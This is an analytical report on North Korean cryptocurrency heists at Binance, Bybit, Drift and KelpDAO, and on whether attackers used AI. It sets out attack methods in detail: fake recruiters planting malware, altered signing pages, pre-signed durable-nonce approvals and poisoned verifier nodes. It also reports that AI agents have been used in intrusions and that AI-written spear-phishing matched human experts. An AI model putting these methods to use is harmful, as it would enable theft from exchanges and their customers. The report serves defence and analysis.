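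No reliable public headcount exists for TraderTraitor. The South Korean government has estimated that North Korea's whole cyber force has several thousand people, but that includes spies and others who don't steal cryptocurrency. A team of about ten seems plausible for a campaign like the one against DMM, but that is a guess based on the roles involved, and some of those people could be working on several campaigns at once.

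### How long it takes

The thieves spend the time before the infection winning the target's trust, and the time after it finding a route to the money. The Security Alliance estimates dwell times of eight weeks at Binance, six at both Bitget and LayerZero, and three at AFX, another victim. The thieves exploited LayerZero's system for passing messages between blockchains to rob KelpDAO.

The eight-week estimate for Binance is much shorter than the five months between the first infection in June and the theft. Eight weeks before 29 October is the start of September, so the estimate seems to leave out the June infection. That is reasonable, because the attackers had no known access over the summer. But Engineer B ran the assignment only after two interviews, so the eight weeks may include some of the time spent winning B's trust.

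For the three thefts with the most detailed accounts, the split looks roughly like this:

| Theft | Winning trust | Between access and theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ronin | Less than 12 weeks, including the time inside, if the approaches began in 2022 | Unclear |
| DMM Bitcoin | At most seven weeks, from late March to mid-May | At least two weeks after the attackers got into Ginco's communications; up to nine if the infection came in late March |
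| Binance | Up to four weeks in September | Between four and eight weeks |

The uncertainty about DMM comes from the date of the infection. The Record's *FBI attributes largest crypto hack of 2024 to North Korea’s TraderTraitor* says the hackers compromised the wallet company in late March, but The Hacker News dates only the recruiter's first contact to March. If the employee ran the test within days of that contact, the attackers needed only those days to win the employee's trust and spent most of the nine weeks preparing the theft.

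Calendar time also overstates the work involved. A recruiter can hold a dozen conversations at once, and an infected computer can sit untouched for days while the attackers do something else. At Binance, weeks passed between when the attackers infected B's computer and when they moved to the wallet engineers' machines, and they may have spent much of that time waiting.

### Why the effort pays

The DMM theft gives a rough sense of the return. Suppose ten people worked on it full time for nine weeks. That is 90 person-weeks for $308 million, or about $3.4 million per person-week. Even if 49 out of 50 such campaigns failed after the same amount of work, the average would still be about $68,000 per person-week, before subtracting frozen funds and the money launderers' cut. Most failed attempts probably take far less work, since they end after a few messages. For the same amount of work as the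 DMM theft, a successful $16 million theft would bring in about $180,000 per person-week.

These numbers are only illustrative, but the conclusion would be the same if the team were three times larger or smaller. Labour costs little compared with what a successful theft brings in, so its cost doesn't stop a state from running these campaigns. The shortage of people who can hold a convincing technical interview in a foreign language limits how many campaigns the state can run at once. Cheaper labour, including from AI, would probably have its largest effect by letting attackers pursue more targets and smaller ones.

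### Which controls would help

The most direct protection against a malicious coding test is to run it on a machine with nothing worth stealing. The National Police Agency, NISC and FSA advise employees to keep such code off their work computers or to use a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. Trend Micro also recommends a restricted environment. If Engineer B had used a separate machine with no access to Binance, the attackers probably could not have used the assignment to get into the company.

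Taking the fake test on a personal laptop is safer only if the owner never uses that laptop for work. Otherwise the attackers may find work passwords and session cookies on it. The Japanese alert therefore also tells employees not to open sensitive company systems on personal computers without permission, and Sky Mavis introduced work-only devices after the Ronin theft. Companies need to keep such tests off work computers and work off personal computers, because either rule alone leaves a route from the fake test to the company's systems.

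Engineers also need a way to follow these rules without admitting they are looking for another job. A company could give every developer a disposable virtual machine for untrusted code and not ask how they use it. That seems more realistic than expecting people to tell their employer about every interview. The machine would also have to handle documents, because the Sky Mavis engineer downloaded what looked like a job offer rather than a coding test.

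If the attackers get in anyway, the company may still have weeks to find them. The Japanese alert recommends checking for logins at unusual times, from unfamiliar places or devices, or while the employee's computer is switched off. These checks could have exposed the attackers at Ginco if they used the stolen session cookies on their own machines. But Trend Micro thinks they controlled the employee's infected computer remotely, which would have made the device and location look normal. The same problem arose at Binance, where the attackers worked from an engineer's computer on the day of the theft.

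Limits on access are more dependable, because they still apply when the attackers look exactly like the employee. The alert recommends giving people only the permissions they need, for only as long as they need them. At Ronin, removing the Axie DAO's permission in December 2021 would have blocked the way the attackers got the fifth approval. Trend Micro recommends that companies also track which suppliers' employees and computers can reach their systems, the measure DMM most needed.

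### Why the warnings did not prevent the Binance breach

The industry had been warned about this kind of threat since 2022. CISA, the US government's cyber-security agency, issued *TraderTraitor*, an advisory for blockchain companies, in April of that year. The FBI published advice on North Korean social engineering, the manipulation of people to gain access, in September 2024, and the Japanese alert followed that December. Binance's security chief gave another warning in July 2026, a month after the first infection and about two months before the fake recruiter contacted Engineer B.

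It is not known whether B saw that warning, but it could easily have failed to protect B even if B had read it carefully. The recruiter used a genuine recruitment platform, and the supposed chief executive appeared on a video call. The Japanese alert had told employees to ask for a video call and to be suspicious if the other person refused several times. By 2026, an engineer who followed that advice could have become more confident that the job was real.

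The warning also depended on B raising any doubts with Binance's security team, which would have meant revealing the job search. And a warning doesn't change what a program can do once somebody runs it.

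## How were authorised signers and wallet software turned against their owners?

Infecting a computer gives attackers access, but to empty a multisignature wallet they must also obtain the signers' approvals or bypass them. On 21 February 2025, the attackers obtained approvals from Bybit's signers by changing what the signers saw. To do this, they broke into Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to manage its cold wallet, rather than Bybit itself.

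### Bybit: an altered web page

Bybit brought in two security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, and Safe ran its own investigation. All three investigations traced the theft to Safe's systems. Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack* reports Sygnia's timeline. On 4 February a Safe developer downloaded a malicious project, which gave the attackers access to the developer's computer. From 5 to 17 February they worked inside Safe's account at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service. On 19 February they changed the code of the web page that Safe's customers used to approve transfers.

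Safe's developers had to enter a password and pass a second login check, but the attackers bypassed both by using AWS tokens that were already active, according to Safe's preliminary report of 6 March, as described in CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. The session cookies stolen from Ginco's employee worked in the same way. The attackers also kept to the developer's normal working hours, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, and nobody noticed them until the theft.

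The attackers' code targeted only Bybit, one of Safe's many customers. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that Safe's page worked normally except when Bybit was about to execute a transaction. Bybit's signers then reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they approved gave the attackers control of the cold wallet's smart contract.

*Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the malicious code disappeared from Safe's site two minutes after the theft. But investigators found a copy in a Chrome browser's saved files, and the news site CoinGape reports that a public web archive also had one. The altered page had been online for about two days. Anyone who compared it with a trusted copy during that time could have caught the change, but neither Safe nor Bybit seems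 to have had a system for doing this.

According to DL News, Sygnia found no flaw in Safe's smart contracts and no sign that the attackers had entered Bybit's systems. In a statement published by AAP as *Bybit Confirms Security Integrity Amid Safe (Wallet) Incident*, Bybit presented these findings as reaffirming the integrity of its infrastructure. That is fair for Bybit's network but too generous to its approval process, because Bybit let its signers rely on another company's web page to see what they were approving for a wallet that held about $1.5 billion. The FBI publicly blamed TraderTraitor on 26 February, five days after the theft.

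### What a blind signer sees

A Safe wallet is a smart contract, and its signers approve instructions to it. An instruction has several parts, including the destination, the amount and any code the wallet should run. Software condenses these parts into a hash, a 256-bit number usually written as 64 characters, and the signing device signs that hash. Changing any part of the instruction changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the instruction.

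Suppose a company wants to move 10,000 ether from its cold wallet to its hot wallet, and three signers have to approve.

| | Honest page | Altered page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the signer reads on the computer | Send 10,000 ether to our hot wallet | Send 10,000 ether to our hot wallet |
| What the page sends to the signing device | The hash of that transfer | The hash of an instruction to replace the wallet's rules |
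| What the device displays | 64 characters | 64 different characters |
| What happens after three approvals | The ether reaches the hot wallet | The attackers control the cold wallet |

All three signers open the same page, and none of them knows what the 64 characters should be, so they can't recognise the wrong ones. Even if they read the characters to each other over the phone, the characters would match, because the page sent all three devices the same false instruction.

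A made-up example shows how little protection the extra signers add. Suppose there is a 2% chance that attackers have altered the page before a given transfer, and each signer approves a normal-looking transfer 99% of the time. The theft then succeeds 1.98% of the time with one signer and 1.94% of the time with three. But if one of the three also computes the expected hash on a separate, clean computer and catches a mismatch 95% of the time, the figure falls to about 0.1%.

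At Bybit, one bad approval was enough to lose the whole wallet because the wallet allowed delegate calls. A delegate call lets a wallet run another contract's code as its own, which is useful for combining several actions or adding new functions. The attackers used one to replace the wallet's rules with their own, and after that they didn't need any more approvals. Fang and Werlau (2025), in *ByBit Billion Dollar Hack Smart Contracts Forensics Timeline*, call the delegate call "a feature not a bug", though they see room for improvement. They also found that the attackers put the malicious contract on the blockchain three days before the theft and altered Safe's page a day later.

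### Radiant Capital and WazirX: two earlier warnings

Before the Bybit theft, false displays had deceived signers at two other platforms. In July 2024 thieves took about $235 million from WazirX, an Indian exchange, and in October 2024 about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending service that runs on smart contracts. The joint government statement that Japan's economy ministry published in January 2025 attributes both thefts to North Korea.

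At Radiant, the attackers changed what signers saw on their own computers rather than on a shared page. In September 2024 someone posing as a former contractor sent a Radiant developer an infected file to review, and the infection spread to colleagues. By October the attackers controlled at least three developers' computers, which displayed ordinary transactions while the signing devices received malicious ones. Radiant had also tested the transactions in a simulator, a tool that predicts what a transaction will do, and found nothing wrong, presumably because the simulator was testing the harmless version shown on the screen.

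Radiant's wallet required approval from three of its eleven signers. Adding signers without raising the number of required approvals makes a wallet easier to rob, because attackers have more people to try. If they have an independent 5% chance of compromising each signer, their chance of compromising at least three is about 1.5% with eleven signers and 0.1% with five.

Unlike Bybit, WazirX needed an outside company to approve its transfers. Three of WazirX's own signers had to approve each one, followed by Liminal, which provided the wallet's software and security checks. Liminal also approved the malicious transaction, so the fourth approval did not stop the theft. WazirX said the details on Liminal's interface did not match what its signers had signed. Liminal denied that its systems had been breached and suggested that WazirX's computers had been compromised.

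Both thefts were public knowledge months before the Bybit heist. An exchange that had studied them would have known that its signers could be shown a false display and that a single approval could give an attacker control of a whole wallet.

### Drift: approvals collected in advance

The thieves who robbed Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, spent about six months getting to know its contributors. In autumn 2025 they introduced themselves at a major cryptocurrency conference as a quantitative trading firm that wanted to use the platform. They understood how Drift worked and had professional backgrounds that contributors could verify. Over the following months they sought out particular contributors at conferences in several countries and discussed trading strategies with them in a group chat.

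The attackers also behaved like customers. According to *Drift Protocol Exploit*, by the US law firm Crowell & Moring, they joined working sessions, helped fix minor problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. Few companies would suspect a client who did this. Even if the attackers lost the whole deposit, it would have been small compared with the roughly $285 million they took.

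The attackers then compromised contributors' devices, partly through malicious apps, and obtained approvals from members of Drift's Security Council, the group of signers who could change how the platform worked. It is less clear whether they obtained these approvals mainly by getting signers to approve disguised transactions or by using malware on a device. CoinGape's *Drift Hack Update* reports that the attackers quickly wiped the evidence, which may explain the uncertainty.

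An ordinary Solana transaction expires about a minute after the wallet prepares it, so a thief who obtains a signature has to use it almost immediately. But Solana also offers durable nonces, which replace the expiring part of the transaction with a stored value so that people in different places have time to sign. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) explains that approvals signed this way can stay valid indefinitely. The thieves could therefore collect one approval, wait for another, and use both when they chose.

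c4lvin (2026), in *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit*, dates the first preparations on the blockchain to 23 March. Three days later Drift changed its council to require two approvals out of five, with no delay before an approved change took effect, according to QuiverCrypto's *Drift Protocol Exploit*. The change should have been a setback for the thieves, because they needed approvals that were valid under the new arrangement. They had them by 30 March, as Blockaid's *$285M Gone* reports, so it held them up for four days at most.

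QuiverCrypto suggests that the attackers may have anticipated or even influenced the change, but offers no evidence. Either way, the change helped them. If each signer again has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of compromising two of the five is 2.3%, about 20 times the chance of compromising three.

On 1 April Drift made a genuine test withdrawal from its insurance fund. According to EtherWorld's *$280M Lost in Drift Protocol Hack*, the attackers then submitted two transactions that council members had already signed. The two were four Solana slots apart, and a slot lasts about 0.4 seconds, so the attackers had full administrative control in under two seconds. They used it to list a worthless token, switch off the safeguards on withdrawals, and borrow real assets against the token's made-up value.

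### KelpDAO: false data for a signing service

Seventeen days later, attackers took about $292 million from KelpDAO without deceiving any human signer. KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its users have deposited to earn interest. Users can move rsETH between blockchains over a bridge, which holds tokens on one chain and releases them when it receives proof of a matching transaction on another. GRIP's *Long cons, fake assets, and false data* cites a TRM Labs estimate that the Drift and KelpDAO thefts accounted for 76% of the cryptocurrency that hackers had stolen in 2026 up to then.

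A blockchain can't directly read data from another blockchain, so the bridge relied on a verifier, a service that checks the first chain and signs a statement of the results. LayerZero, the company whose technology the bridge used, ran this verifier on several servers, each with its own signing key. The servers got their data about the first chain from other computers, called RPC nodes, and the attackers targeted those nodes.

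According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), on 6 March the attackers persuaded a developer who helped run the nodes to download a malicious project. They used the developer's stolen sessions to explore LayerZero's cloud systems from 30 March to 16 April, and took control of two nodes over the next two days. Those nodes then gave false answers only to the verifier and kept giving correct ones to LayerZero's monitoring tools.

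The verifier also consulted an outside provider, whose correct answers would have contradicted the two false ones. At 16:30 UTC on 18 April the attackers flooded that provider with traffic. The verifier was designed to keep working when a source failed, so it relied on the two nodes the attackers controlled. At 17:35 the bridge released 116,500 rsETH in response to a message that the attackers had forged and the verifier had signed with its genuine keys. This was an automated version of the Bybit theft, in which several signers all relied on one false view. A verifier that stopped signing whenever it lost its outside source would have blocked the theft, but anyone able to flood that source could then have halted the bridge.

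A second verifier could also have blocked it. KelpDAO's bridge had once required two, but its owner had changed the setting to one. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, said the incident resulted directly from that choice. KelpDAO replied that LayerZero's staff had approved the setting without warning that it was risky, according to Crypto News Australia's *KelpDAO Blames LayerZero for $292M Exploit, Plans Chainlink-Powered Relaunch*.

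KelpDAO has a good case against LayerZero. OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO Hack* notes that LayerZero's best-practice guide recommended several verifiers, but its default reference materials included setups with one. About 47% of the applications built on LayerZero had a similar setup at the time, the news site ForkLog reports. Since so many customers made the same mistake, LayerZero had probably made it too easy to make. In May LayerZero apologised for its poor communication and conceded that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transfers, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026). LayerZero no longer lets applications use its verifier as their only one.

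The security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike, which LayerZero hired, have high confidence that North Korea was responsible but only medium confidence that the group was TraderTraitor.

KelpDAO limited the damage by freezing its main contracts 46 minutes after the theft, according to QuiverCrypto's *Kelp DAO Bridge Exploit*. Five minutes later the attackers tried and failed to take another 40,000 rsETH, worth about $95 million. A third attempt also failed. Two days after the theft, the Arbitrum Security Council froze about $71 million of the stolen money.

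### Bitget: a compromised wallet system

Less is public about the Bitget theft of September 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Bitget Says Suspected North Korean Hackers Stole $351.6M After Backend Compromise* (2026), the exchange said that suspected North Korean hackers had compromised a backend wallet system and spoofed transaction data. The estimated loss later rose from $351.6 million to $388 million. The €332.8 million figure in Euronews' *North Korean hackers suspected in €332.8m crypto heist* (2026) matches the later total at about $1.17 to the euro.

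"Spoofed" suggests that part of the system approved transfers based on false information, as LayerZero's verifier did. It could also mean that the attackers falsified what Bitget's staff saw while the money was leaving. The first case would require fixing how transfers are approved, and the second how they are monitored. The attackers who robbed Binance a month later also went through the internal systems around its wallets.

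### What the attackers had to know

These attackers needed to understand their targets' wallets better than many of the people who used them. The Bybit attackers had to know that one approval could replace all of a wallet's rules. The Drift attackers had to know how long an approval could stay valid and how the platform valued collateral. The KelpDAO attackers had to know which computers the verifier relied on and what it did when one stopped responding.

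Some of the information the attackers needed was public. Delegate calls and durable nonces are documented features, and the attackers could read the public contract code for as long as they liked before touching a victim's systems. They needed access to those systems to learn other things, such as how Safe published its web page or how LayerZero's nodes fitted together. They spent 13 days in Safe's cloud account before changing the page, and 17 days exploring LayerZero's systems before taking over its nodes.

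The attackers also had to resist smaller thefts. Once they controlled Safe's page, they could probably have deceived other customers straight away, but any theft would have alerted Safe and ended their chance to rob Bybit. Because they limited the change to one customer, other users and anyone testing the page saw nothing unusual.

The attackers at Safe had to wait for Bybit's signers to start a transfer. They waited two days, but it could have been much longer, since exchanges don't move money out of cold storage on a fixed public schedule. Every extra day gave Safe another chance to find the altered code. The Drift attackers avoided this wait because they already held the approvals. At LayerZero, the attackers had to finish before somebody asked why an outside data provider was failing, and they needed 65 minutes.

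Getting access to the right supplier, and keeping that access without being noticed, was probably harder to copy than the technical knowledge. Three thefts between July 2024 and February 2025 used false displays to get signers' approval, so other attackers could learn the method from public reports.

### Which defences would have helped

An independent check would probably have stopped the three thefts with the fullest public accounts. A time delay could also have stopped them if someone had used it to look for problems.

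| Defence | Bybit | Drift | KelpDAO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readable signing | Probably enough | Probably enough, if signers used separate devices | No help |
| Independent check | Probably enough | Probably enough | Probably enough |
| Time delay | Enough if somebody checked pending changes | Enough if somebody checked pending changes | An hour would have been enough |
| Limits on withdrawals | Little help | Little help, because the attackers could switch them off | Would have cut the loss |

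With readable signing, the signing device decodes the transaction itself and shows its effect in plain words. Ledger, which makes such devices, has proposed a shared format for specifying how a device should describe each contract's functions. Bybit's signers expected a transfer, so a message that the transaction would run an unknown contract's code should have stopped them if their devices had shown one. But a device can describe only the contracts it has information about. If it shows just a string of 64 characters for anything unfamiliar, attackers can use an unfamiliar contract. Companies would therefore need a rule against signing anything the device can't explain, and signers who keep reading the screen after hundreds of harmless transfers.

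A second check on transactions is useful only if it is truly independent. Radiant's simulator and WazirX's outside approver were both meant to provide such a check, and both failed. Blockaid argues that its co-signing service, which examines each transaction before adding a required signature, could have protected Drift. Blockaid sells this service, but its argument is sound as long as the co-signer works out what the transaction would do from the exact data that the devices are about to sign. Verifiers also need to use separate sources, because two that query the same nodes are barely better than one.

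Software that looks for unusual transfers is a weaker check. The security researcher Oded Vanunu, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, points out that transactions can look normal when an attacker has gained privileged access through deception. At Bybit, the software would also have had to monitor a developer's computer at another company.

Of these defences, a time delay would have been the least disruptive for Drift. The platform's administrator rarely changes, so Drift could have made every such change wait a day without inconveniencing its customers. Its council would then have had 24 hours to notice a change that nobody remembered proposing. Bybit could likewise have delayed changes to its wallet's rules while letting ordinary transfers through immediately, but somebody would still have had to check the pending change using software other than Safe's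 page.

A delay is harder to justify on a bridge, where customers want their money quickly, but KelpDAO could have delayed only very large transfers. It froze its contracts in 46 minutes, so a one-hour wait on anything over, say, $10 million would probably have saved all $292 million, unless the attackers had split the theft into smaller transfers.

Drift's approvals should also have expired. Cyber Management Alliance's *Drift Protocol Hack Explained* recommends shortening validity periods, rechecking old approvals before use, and monitoring unused ones. If each approval had lasted a minute, the attackers would have needed two council members to sign at almost the same time. Expiry would not have protected Bybit, because the attackers there used the signatures as soon as they had them.

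Withdrawal limits have worked at least once. In September 2023 an intruder got into the network of Netcoins, a cryptocurrency trading platform, and tried to take more from its hot wallet than a preset limit allowed. The system blocked the attempts and alerted staff, and the company reported no losses, according to Binance's *Netcoins Thwarts Cyber Attack on Its Platform* (2023). However, the intruder apparently couldn't change the limit. At Drift the attackers controlled the account that set the safeguards. At Bybit they replaced the wallet's rules, which would also have removed any limit written into them.

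Bybit could have limited its losses more crudely, without depending on software, by keeping less money in each wallet. If it had split the $1.5 billion equally among ten cold wallets, each with its own approvals, the attackers would have got about $150 million from the first transfer they tricked the signers into approving. To steal more, they would have had to deceive the signers again before anyone at Bybit noticed that a wallet was empty.

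## Has AI already been used in these thefts?

Most of the work in these thefts went into talking to engineers and studying unfamiliar systems. AI models are good at much of this, which is why many analysts suspect that North Korean hackers already use them. Some North Korean groups do use AI for fraud and cryptocurrency crime, but nobody has shown that an AI ran any large theft unaided. The hijacked internal AI tool at Binance doesn't show this either. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reported four days after the theft that the hackers' use of AI was unconfirmed, despite the article's headline.

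### What would count as evidence

Direct evidence means somebody observed the use of a model. For example, an AI company might find it in its own records, or investigators might recover a fake video. An inference starts from the attack itself, usually from the idea that it was too fast or too precise for people working alone. Experts can base their opinions on either of these or on private information, and outsiders often can't tell which.

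Victims rarely have direct evidence that attackers used AI. Attackers who use a model run it on their own computers or through an AI company's service, so the victim sees only the message, program or transfer that results. Binance had even less to examine because, Sabin reported, the attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went, using what Richard Teng called a "self-destruct mechanism".

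AI companies are in a better position, but each sees only the use of its own models. None can monitor open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. A lack of direct evidence is therefore only a weak reason to think a group worked without AI.

### What AI companies and security teams have observed

Some of the clearest evidence concerns North Korean IT workers, who take remote technology jobs under false identities to earn money for the state. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, reported that such workers had used Claude to get and keep these jobs. It also reported blocking a North Korean campaign to spread malware.

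Other evidence involves deepfakes, AI-generated or AI-altered videos that imitate real people. The *Threat Intelligence Newsletter* (2026) from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, reports that the group UNC1069 used deepfakes to deceive targets at financial technology firms and infected Apple computers with several kinds of malware. Security researchers link UNC1069 to North Korea. Tata Communications' *Threat Intelligence Advisory Report* (2026), published five days later, describes the same group using AI to help steal cryptocurrency credentials. Both publications summarise other people's research, so they may well be describing the same investigation.

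Evidence of a deepfake is stronger when a recording survives, because investigators can examine it for signs of alteration. If an employee only remembers an odd-looking face, a bad connection could also explain it. The published accounts don't establish whether the face of the supposed chief executive on Engineer B's video call was real.

Even with a perfect deepfake, a person still has to hold the conversation, unless software does that too. In the cases above, AI helped people carry out a fraud, the lowest of the three levels of involvement.

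AI has done much more in attacks with other aims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including spying and extortion campaigns in which agents did much of the work. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One extortion group stole a victim's access to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The group also probed an identity service for blockchain applications, a field closely related to cryptocurrency.

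Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show what some attackers have managed, not what is typical. None of the intrusions used its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes.

### What the rise in fake job applicants shows

Vijay Balasubramaniyan is chief executive of Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting fake voices and video. He told Sabin that fraudulent applications from North Koreans made up 1 in 47 of the job applications Pindrop's customers received in 2026, up from 1 in 343 a year earlier. He thinks cheap AI tools caused the increase.

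The sevenfold rise in one year is a vendor's count from its own customers, who may have bought the product because they already had a problem with fake applicants. Pindrop may also have become better at spotting North Korean applicants, or gained customers in the industries they prefer. The count includes North Korean applicants whether or not they used AI. Balasubramaniyan attributes the rise to AI, which is plausible because Anthropic directly observed North Korean workers using a model for this purpose.

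These workers want a company to hire them, whereas the thieves at Binance pretended to be the company doing the hiring. But both frauds require a false identity that holds up for weeks, fluent written English and enough technical knowledge to discuss programming. The fake recruiter's job is easier in one respect, because interviewers choose the questions and don't have to answer them. So if AI can get a weak programmer through a technical interview, it can probably also help someone conduct one.

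### How speculation about AI turned into headlines

Much of the press coverage of AI in these heists traces back to one cautious sentence in TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (April 2026). TRM wrote that its analysts had "begun to speculate" that North Korean hackers were using AI to research targets and for social engineering. It pointed to the increasing precision of attacks like the one on Drift, which took weeks of manipulating complicated blockchain features. North Korean hackers had traditionally concentrated on simpler thefts of private keys.

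The increasing precision of these thefts is weak evidence that the attackers used AI, though it is reasonable to suspect they did. The WazirX and Radiant thefts in 2024 and the Bybit theft in early 2025 also required detailed knowledge of the victims' wallets, so the increase in precision began well before 2026. A well-funded team with years of practice should get better even without AI. The Drift attackers spent months meeting contributors in person, which may explain much of what they knew.

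TRM also attributes the Drift theft to a North Korean group other than TraderTraitor. Even if AI helped the Drift attackers, that would be weak evidence of whether the people who robbed Binance used it.

Later coverage sounded more certain. The Next Web (2026) reported that experts believed the April attackers had used AI to select targets and design exploits (methods for taking advantage of a flaw), although TRM's sentence had not mentioned designing exploits. After the Binance theft, a Bloomberg story republished by Claims Journal called TRM's speculation an "assessment". The headline on Constantin's article then presented the use of AI as a fact, as did the title of EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026), although the EconoTimes article itself only suggested that AI might be helping.

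Bloomberg also obtained new opinions, which EconoTimes summarised. Nick Carlsen, a senior investigator at TRM Labs, said that TraderTraitor's recent techniques pointed to extensive use of AI. This is a much stronger claim than TRM made in April. Carlsen may have seen evidence that the firm hasn't published, but because he works there, his statement isn't independent confirmation. Park Seong-su, a threat researcher at the security firm Zscaler, said AI can reduce the expertise and time that an operation needs. His statement is about what AI can do and isn't evidence that TraderTraitor used it.

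According to EconoTimes, experts estimate that TraderTraitor may have only about a dozen members. If so, its output is large for so few people, and AI could partly explain it. But there is no comparable headcount from before capable AI models existed, and the dozen may not include everyone who writes the group's malware or launders its money.

TraderTraitor probably uses AI for research and writing messages. Models are cheap and good at both, and other North Koreans already use them for similar work. But this argument depends on how useful AI is in general, and hardly at all on anything observed at Binance.

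### Why the Binance transfers show automation but not necessarily AI

Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, argued that nobody could have approved the transfers one by one, given their frequency and scale. "It had to have been done by a computer," he told Sabin. Chainalysis also thought how quickly the hackers laundered money and destroyed evidence pointed to automation throughout the heist.

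Jardine's conclusion is sound, but it doesn't distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary script. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* notes that scripts speed up the movement of money even without advanced machine learning.

Elliptic's analysis of the stolen funds gives a better way to tell the two apart. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that Elliptic traced more than 40,000 transactions across 11 blockchains in less than four days, an average of about one every nine seconds. On the Tron network alone, the rate peaked at 1,300 an hour, or one every 2.8 seconds. But the transfers came at regular intervals and in preset amounts, and the software repeated failed operations, whereas an agent would more likely have worked out why they failed and tried another approach. Tom Robinson of Elliptic concluded that the laundering was clearly automated but that nothing demonstrated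 "an AI agent making decisions".

These patterns matter more than speed, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an investigator initially thinks an AI agent and an ordinary script are equally likely. If each would make very fast transfers 95% of the time, seeing fast transfers leaves the probability of an agent at 50%. But if a script would use regular intervals and preset amounts 80% of the time, and an agent only 20% of the time, seeing that pattern lowers the probability of an agent to 20%.

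AI could still have been involved in ways that a blockchain doesn't record. A model might have written the script, or an agent might have started it and left it to run. Pauses between transfers also don't show whether a person was directing them. About 233 million of the stolen XRP sat untouched for four days before moving to six new addresses on 2 November. A person may have chosen that moment, but a program with a timer could have produced the same delay.

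### Official warnings from India

Indian authorities have gone further than American ones in publicly linking AI agents to theft. In early November 2026 the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), part of the home ministry, warned that criminals were using AI agents to break into financial systems, steal funds and erase the evidence (Ranjan, 2026, *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*).

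CERT-In, the national cyber-security agency, also warned at about the same time of a campaign it calls Crafty Falcon. Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) reports that the targets included cryptocurrency exchanges, digital lenders and payment companies. According to IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026), the agency's investigation found that the attackers were using publicly available AI platforms. These platforms could write attack scripts for a particular target, adjust malware according to how a system responded, and carry out large parts of an attack with little human involvement.

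This is stronger evidence than the opinions about Binance, because CERT-In was describing the findings of an investigation into ongoing attacks. It also fits Anthropic's observation that publicly available agent software can now automate each step of an intrusion. But the press reports don't explain how CERT-In established what the AI did, or name any exchange that lost money. All the victims IANS names in October's attacks are lenders, including the State Bank of India.

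With "minimal human intervention", a person could also still make the most important decisions. They could choose the victim, supply a stolen password and approve the final transfer, while an agent did everything in between. The agent would then be working under human direction, even if the person spent only an hour on the theft.

The warnings also suggest that unrepaired weaknesses are still the defenders' main problem. Attackers returned to companies that had not fully fixed the flaws from earlier attacks, and they often struck at weekends and on holidays, when fewer people were watching. They tested compromised systems with small transactions before trying larger ones, so a company that investigates every unauthorised transfer, however small, may get some notice before a big theft. However, an automated attacker could leave it very little time to react.

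### How far AI has got at each stage

The table gives the highest level of AI involvement that these public reports support. It separates cryptocurrency crime by North Korean groups from attacks by others, because an extortion gang's use of a capability doesn't prove that TraderTraitor has used it.

| Stage | North Korean groups | Other attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a target and winning trust | AI assisted people: deepfakes against financial technology firms | Agents under direction: a Russian espionage group's phishing, described by Anthropic |
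| First access | AI assisted people: theft of cryptocurrency credentials | Agents under direction: Anthropic's cases and the campaign CERT-In described |
| Movement through the network | No AI use established | Agents under direction: the same cases |
| Control of approval | No AI use established | Unclear: I4C warned of agents siphoning funds, without public detail on how they got transfers approved |
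| Dispersal of funds | Automation, with no AI agent shown | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Conversion into usable money | Automated swaps between coins, with no AI agent shown | No AI use established |

The public evidence doesn't establish that the attackers in the Binance theft used their own AI at any stage. They may have used it at several, particularly to find engineers and write to them.

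None of the entries reaches the unaided level. The Drift theft clearly didn't, because it involved in-person meetings. The evidence on Binance is less conclusive, since all known contact with Engineer B took place online. But the FBI attributes the theft to an established group of human hackers, and Robinson thought a person was probably overseeing even the automated laundering.

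## Can AI agents win a target's trust over weeks or months?

AI agents can probably win a target's trust over weeks or months through written messages. In the closest experiment so far, an AI agent that chatted with people for a week earned more of their trust than human partners did, but no published experiment has tested an agent on people for months. In live video calls, however, most people said they recognised an AI within seconds.

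The real frauds described above don't show whether AI agents can win a target's trust over weeks or months, because people directed the frauds and investigators rarely know which parts the AI handled. Researchers can track exactly what the AI did by running an experiment.

### Phishing emails

A phishing email tricks its recipient into clicking a link or giving away information, and spear phishing tailors the email to a particular person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested spear phishing emails on 101 people recruited mainly through universities. The participants expected targeted marketing emails and didn't know that the researchers would track their clicks. Each received one of four kinds of email.

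| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking and correcting it | 56% |

The AI also researched each person by searching the web, starting from their university and field, and wrote a profile. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Researching and writing one email took about 34 minutes by hand and cost about four cents when automated.

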